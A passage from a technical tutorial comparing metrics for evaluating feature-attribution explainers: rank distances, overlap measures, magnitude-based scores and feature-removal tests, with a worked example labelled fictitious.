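The footrule total F is 12 for A and 6 for B. The largest possible total for eight features is 32, so 1 − F/32 gives 0.63 for A and 0.81 for B. The footrule penalizes many small errors more heavily than Spearman correlation does. The explainer that swapped every neighbouring pair had a higher Spearman correlation than B, but its footrule total is 8, which is worse than B's. A drawback is that a random ranking averages 0.34 on this scale instead of 0.

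*A New Weighted Spearman's Footrule as A Measure of Distance between Rankings* (Chen, Li and Feng, 2012) cites a theorem that the footrule total is always between one and two times the number of reversed pairs. Kendall's tau is based on that number, so the two measures cannot diverge far. Both give the top and bottom of a list equal weight.

Kumar and Vassilvitskii, in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, add weights for positions and items. Chen and colleagues found a flaw in the position weights. In an example with three items, completely reversing the list gives a distance of 17.5, but a partial rearrangement gives 25. Their version assigns a weight w₁ to moving between first and second place, w₂ to moving between second and third, and so on, and a complete reversal always gives the largest distance.

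However, the result can depend on the weights. If they fall evenly from 7 to 1, A's distance is 30 and B's is 36, so A is better. If they fall from 9 to 3, A's distance is 54 and B's is 48, so B is better.

### Average overlap and other top-weighted measures

*Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) studies distances between lists that stop at k. One of these distances adapts the footrule by placing every missing feature at rank k + 1. At k = 3, A's distance from the reference is 0 and B's is 6, out of a maximum of 12. Unlike recall, this distance depends on the order within the top three.

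A similar distance counts reversed pairs. If two features are both in one list and both missing from the other, their order in the second list is unknown, so the distance adds a penalty p for that pair. For two lists of three features with nothing in common, the total is 9 + 6p, which depends on the arbitrary choice of p. *An information measure for comparing top k lists* (2013) also criticises both distances because missing features dominate them when the lists overlap little.

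Average overlap needs no penalty. It takes the share of features that two lists have in common at each depth, from 1 to D, and averages the shares:

AO = (1/D) Σ |S_d ∩ R_d| / d

S_d and R_d are the top d features of the explainer and the reference. To depth 3, A gets (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.00. B's top feature is wrong, one of its top two is right, and two of its top three are right, so it gets (0 + 1/2 + 2/3)/3 = 0.39. The gap is much larger than on recall at 3 because the feature that B demotes is missing at all three depths.

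Average overlap still depends on the depth D, and its chance level, (D + 1)/2n, rises with D. In the running example, the choice of D does not affect the order, because A leads at every depth. At depth 8 it leads by 0.86 to 0.77.

Rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced, replaces the cutoff with weights that shrink gradually:

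RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) × |S_d ∩ R_d| / d

The persistence parameter p is between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top. The sum is infinite, which suits search results but not a short list of features. *Finding Influential Bloggers* (2015) stops the sum at the end of the list and uses p = 0.85. With eight features, two identical rankings would then score only 0.73. Dividing by 1 − p⁸ restores the maximum to 1, and gives these scores:

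| Persistence | Weight on the first three depths | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 48% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

B's score more than doubles as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so a rank-biased overlap means little without its p. The score also depends on how ties are broken. When Corsi and Urbano compared search rankings, breaking ties by document ID inflated the scores, because tied documents ended up in the same order in both lists. Breaking ties between features by column order would do the same. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides software for rank-biased overlap and three related measures, including a rank-biased recall.

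### Measures that use the sizes of the scores

Two models can share their most important features and still behave very differently. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) describes two models that rank job candidates. One uses the candidate's university to adjust for different grading schemes, while the other favours some universities and penalises others. The top two features are probably the same for both: the university, and whether the candidate meets the job's requirements. Only the sizes of the attribution scores would show that the biased model relies more on the university.

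**Pearson correlation** uses those sizes:

r = Σ(φ − φ̄)(g − ḡ) / √(Σ(φ − φ̄)² × Σ(g − ḡ)²)

Here φ is the explainer's score for a feature, g is the feature's reference importance, and φ̄ and ḡ are their averages. The running example gives only ranks for A and B, so we assume each explainer assigns the eight reference values according to its own ranking. For instance, B gives 0.40 to feature 2 and 0.08 to feature 1. The Pearson correlation is then 0.96 for A and 0.47 for B.

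Pearson correlation ignores differences in scale and offset. An explainer that gave feature 1 a score of 0.1525 and feature 8 a score of 0.1135, with the rest spaced proportionally between them, would get a correlation of 1, even though it makes all the features look almost equally important.

**Normalised squared error** does penalise that mistake:

NSE = Σ(φ − g)² / Σ(g − ḡ)²

A perfect explanation gets 0, and one that gives every feature the average importance gets 1. The nearly flat explanation gets 0.81, A gets 0.09 and B gets 1.07, so by this measure B is slightly worse than giving every feature the average importance. The explainer's scores and the reference must be in the same units, because doubling every score in a perfect explanation would raise the error from 0 to 1.95.

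**The share of attribution given to null features**, which Katakam calls noise mass, is

Σ over null features |φ| / Σ over all features |φ|

The share of attribution given to null features avoids the way rank measures exaggerate tiny scores. If 15 null features together receive 1% of the attribution, the measure is 0.01, whatever their order. But an explainer can get a perfect 0 by giving all the attribution to the least important relevant feature, so this measure needs to be used with another. It also requires agreement on which features are null, and the running example has no null features.

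These are the scores for A and B on the main measures, with the average for a random ranking. The last two rows use the borrowed values. Higher is better in every row except the last.

| Measure | A | B | Random ranking | Better explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.38 | A |
| Average overlap to depth 3 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.25 | A |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.49 | A |
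| Spearman correlation | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.00 | B |
| Kendall's tau | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.00 | B |
| Footrule, as 1 − F/32 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.34 | B |
| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.00 | A |
| Normalised squared error | 0.09 | 1.07 | 2.00 | A |

B scores better on the measures that give every rank equal weight. Pearson correlation and squared error agree with recall because the top three features have most of the importance.

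### Pearson correlation or ranks

Jukić and colleagues argue that Pearson correlation is better than rank correlation for comparing explainers, because small differences between scores can change the order of unimportant words. In their sentence about *Rashomon*, Kendall's tau is −0.43 and Pearson correlation is 0.99. Across four explainers, four text datasets and two networks, Pearson correlation was never lower than Kendall's tau and was usually higher. Between Integrated Gradients and a SHAP approximation on film reviews, for example, it was 0.94 and tau was 0.68.

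They take the higher Pearson values as a sign that tau was penalising minor differences. But tau is normally lower than Pearson correlation even without such differences. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with a Pearson correlation of 0.45, the expected tau is 0.30. On one dataset, DeepLIFT and the SHAP approximation had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 and a tau of 0.31, so the difference in scale between the two measures could explain the whole gap. On the film reviews, the same two explainers had a Pearson correlation of 0.59 and a tau of 0.29, when a normal distribution would give a tau of 0.40. Disorder among unimportant words may well explain why tau fell below 0.40.

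A few large scores can also dominate Pearson correlation. In the *Rashomon* sentence, removing the word "great" changes the correlation from 0.99 to −1.00, because the two explainers rank the other six words in opposite orders. The high value is reasonable if readers care only about "great", but it would be just as high if that word's large scores came from an error that both explainers shared.

The same thing happened with real data in *DifFRACT*, where the median correlation for text was 0.76 by Pearson and 0.56 by Spearman. The few strongest influences dominated the Pearson correlation. Among weaker influences, those with similar predicted values could differ in effect by a factor of ten or more.

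The choice between Spearman and Pearson correlation can also change which method comes first. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compared three ways of extracting features from a language model. It checked the strongest predicted influences between features against the measured effects of changing those features on 300 conversations. One method had the highest Spearman correlation and another had the highest Pearson correlation. Reporting both is more useful, because a large gap between them is a reason to plot the scores and see whether a few features account for it.

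### Tests that remove features

All the measures so far need reference importances. Removal tests instead change the input and watch the model's output. If s(x) is the model's score for the class it predicted and R is the set of features that an explanation selects, two common tests are:

- **Comprehensiveness:** s(x) − s(x without R). A large drop is good, because it means that the prediction depended on those features.
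- **Sufficiency:** s(x) − s(x with only R). A small drop is good, because it means that those features were enough.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree about the same explanation. Suppose a review contains the words "superb" and "delightful", and either one is enough for the model to call it positive. An explanation that selects only "superb" has perfect sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness is zero because removing that word doesn't change the model's output.

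A third test, infidelity, uses the sizes of the scores. It changes the input many times, uses the attribution scores to predict each change in output, and averages the squared prediction errors, so a lower value is better.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of these three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof is a single example with four features. The model's score is 20 with all the features present, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations then get these results, with the two highest-scored features as R:

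| Attribution scores | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better than the other on one test. The first matches the effect of removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is 0. But the features interact, and keeping just features 1 and 2 leaves a score of only 1. The model is also fairly ordinary, in that adding a feature never lowers its score. The proof shows that reversals can happen, but it doesn't show how often they happen with real models.

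Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the tests check different claims, so the choice of test should depend on the claim an explanation is used to make. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that the decision depended on three reasons, or that those reasons alone were enough for a refusal. Comprehensiveness would test the first claim, and sufficiency would test the second.

Removing features may also change the model's output simply because the altered input, such as a review with half its words missing, is unlike the training data. A test called ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the highest-ranked features from both the training and test data, trains a new model and measures the loss of accuracy. The new model is trained on inputs without those features, but it is not the model that the attributions explain.

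Retraining can hide a model's reliance on a redundant feature. The earlier model f = x₂ + x₃ explains 99% of the variance in the outcome x₁ + x₂, because x₃ is nearly a copy of x₁. Setting x₃ to its average of zero, without retraining, lowers that to 50%, which correctly shows that the model relied on x₃. If we delete x₃ and retrain, the new model can use x₁ and explain 100%, so x₃ looks useless. Testing without retraining is therefore better for explaining a particular model, and retraining is better for finding out what information the data contain.

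Jukić and colleagues point out that ROAR can miss important words. A later version, Recursive ROAR, recalculates the ranking after each round of deletions. This reduces the problem but requires many more training runs. AXE requires neither altered inputs nor retraining, but it cannot distinguish a feature from its proxy.

### A worked report of one result

Consider a fictitious test in which the reference is known exactly. A neural network receives 20 features, but the researchers have set its connections from 15 of them to zero, so those 15 cannot affect the output. The explainer estimates SHAP values from randomly sampled combinations of features, and the researchers run it five times on one prediction, with a different random seed each time. In the five runs, the relevant features take these places:

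| Seed | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

A full report of the result could look like this:

- **Reference:** exact SHAP values for this network and this prediction, with missing features set to their averages. The researchers calculated them from all 32 combinations of the five relevant features.
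- **Size and cutoff:** n = 20, with five relevant features. The researchers chose k = 5 before running the explainer.
- **Tie rule:** rank by absolute value, with midranks for ties. The 15 null features are tied in the reference.

| Measure | Average over seeds | Range | Chance level | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 5 | 0.88 | 0.80–1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Spearman, all 20 features | 0.73 | 0.68–0.76 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
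| Spearman, five relevant features | 0.96 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The recall curve uses the same gold set of five features throughout:

| k | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Chance level | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Ceiling | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

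The Spearman correlation of 0.73 is 97% of the highest possible value, although it would look mediocre on its own. The explainer always ranks the two most important features in the top two places and keeps the relevant features in nearly the right order. Its main weakness is the fifth feature, which ranks below at least one null feature in three of the five runs. Someone who needs only the top two features could rely on a single run for this prediction. Someone who needs the top three should average several runs, because feature 4 ranks third instead of feature 3 in one run. Someone who needs all five should also average several runs, or look at more than five features.
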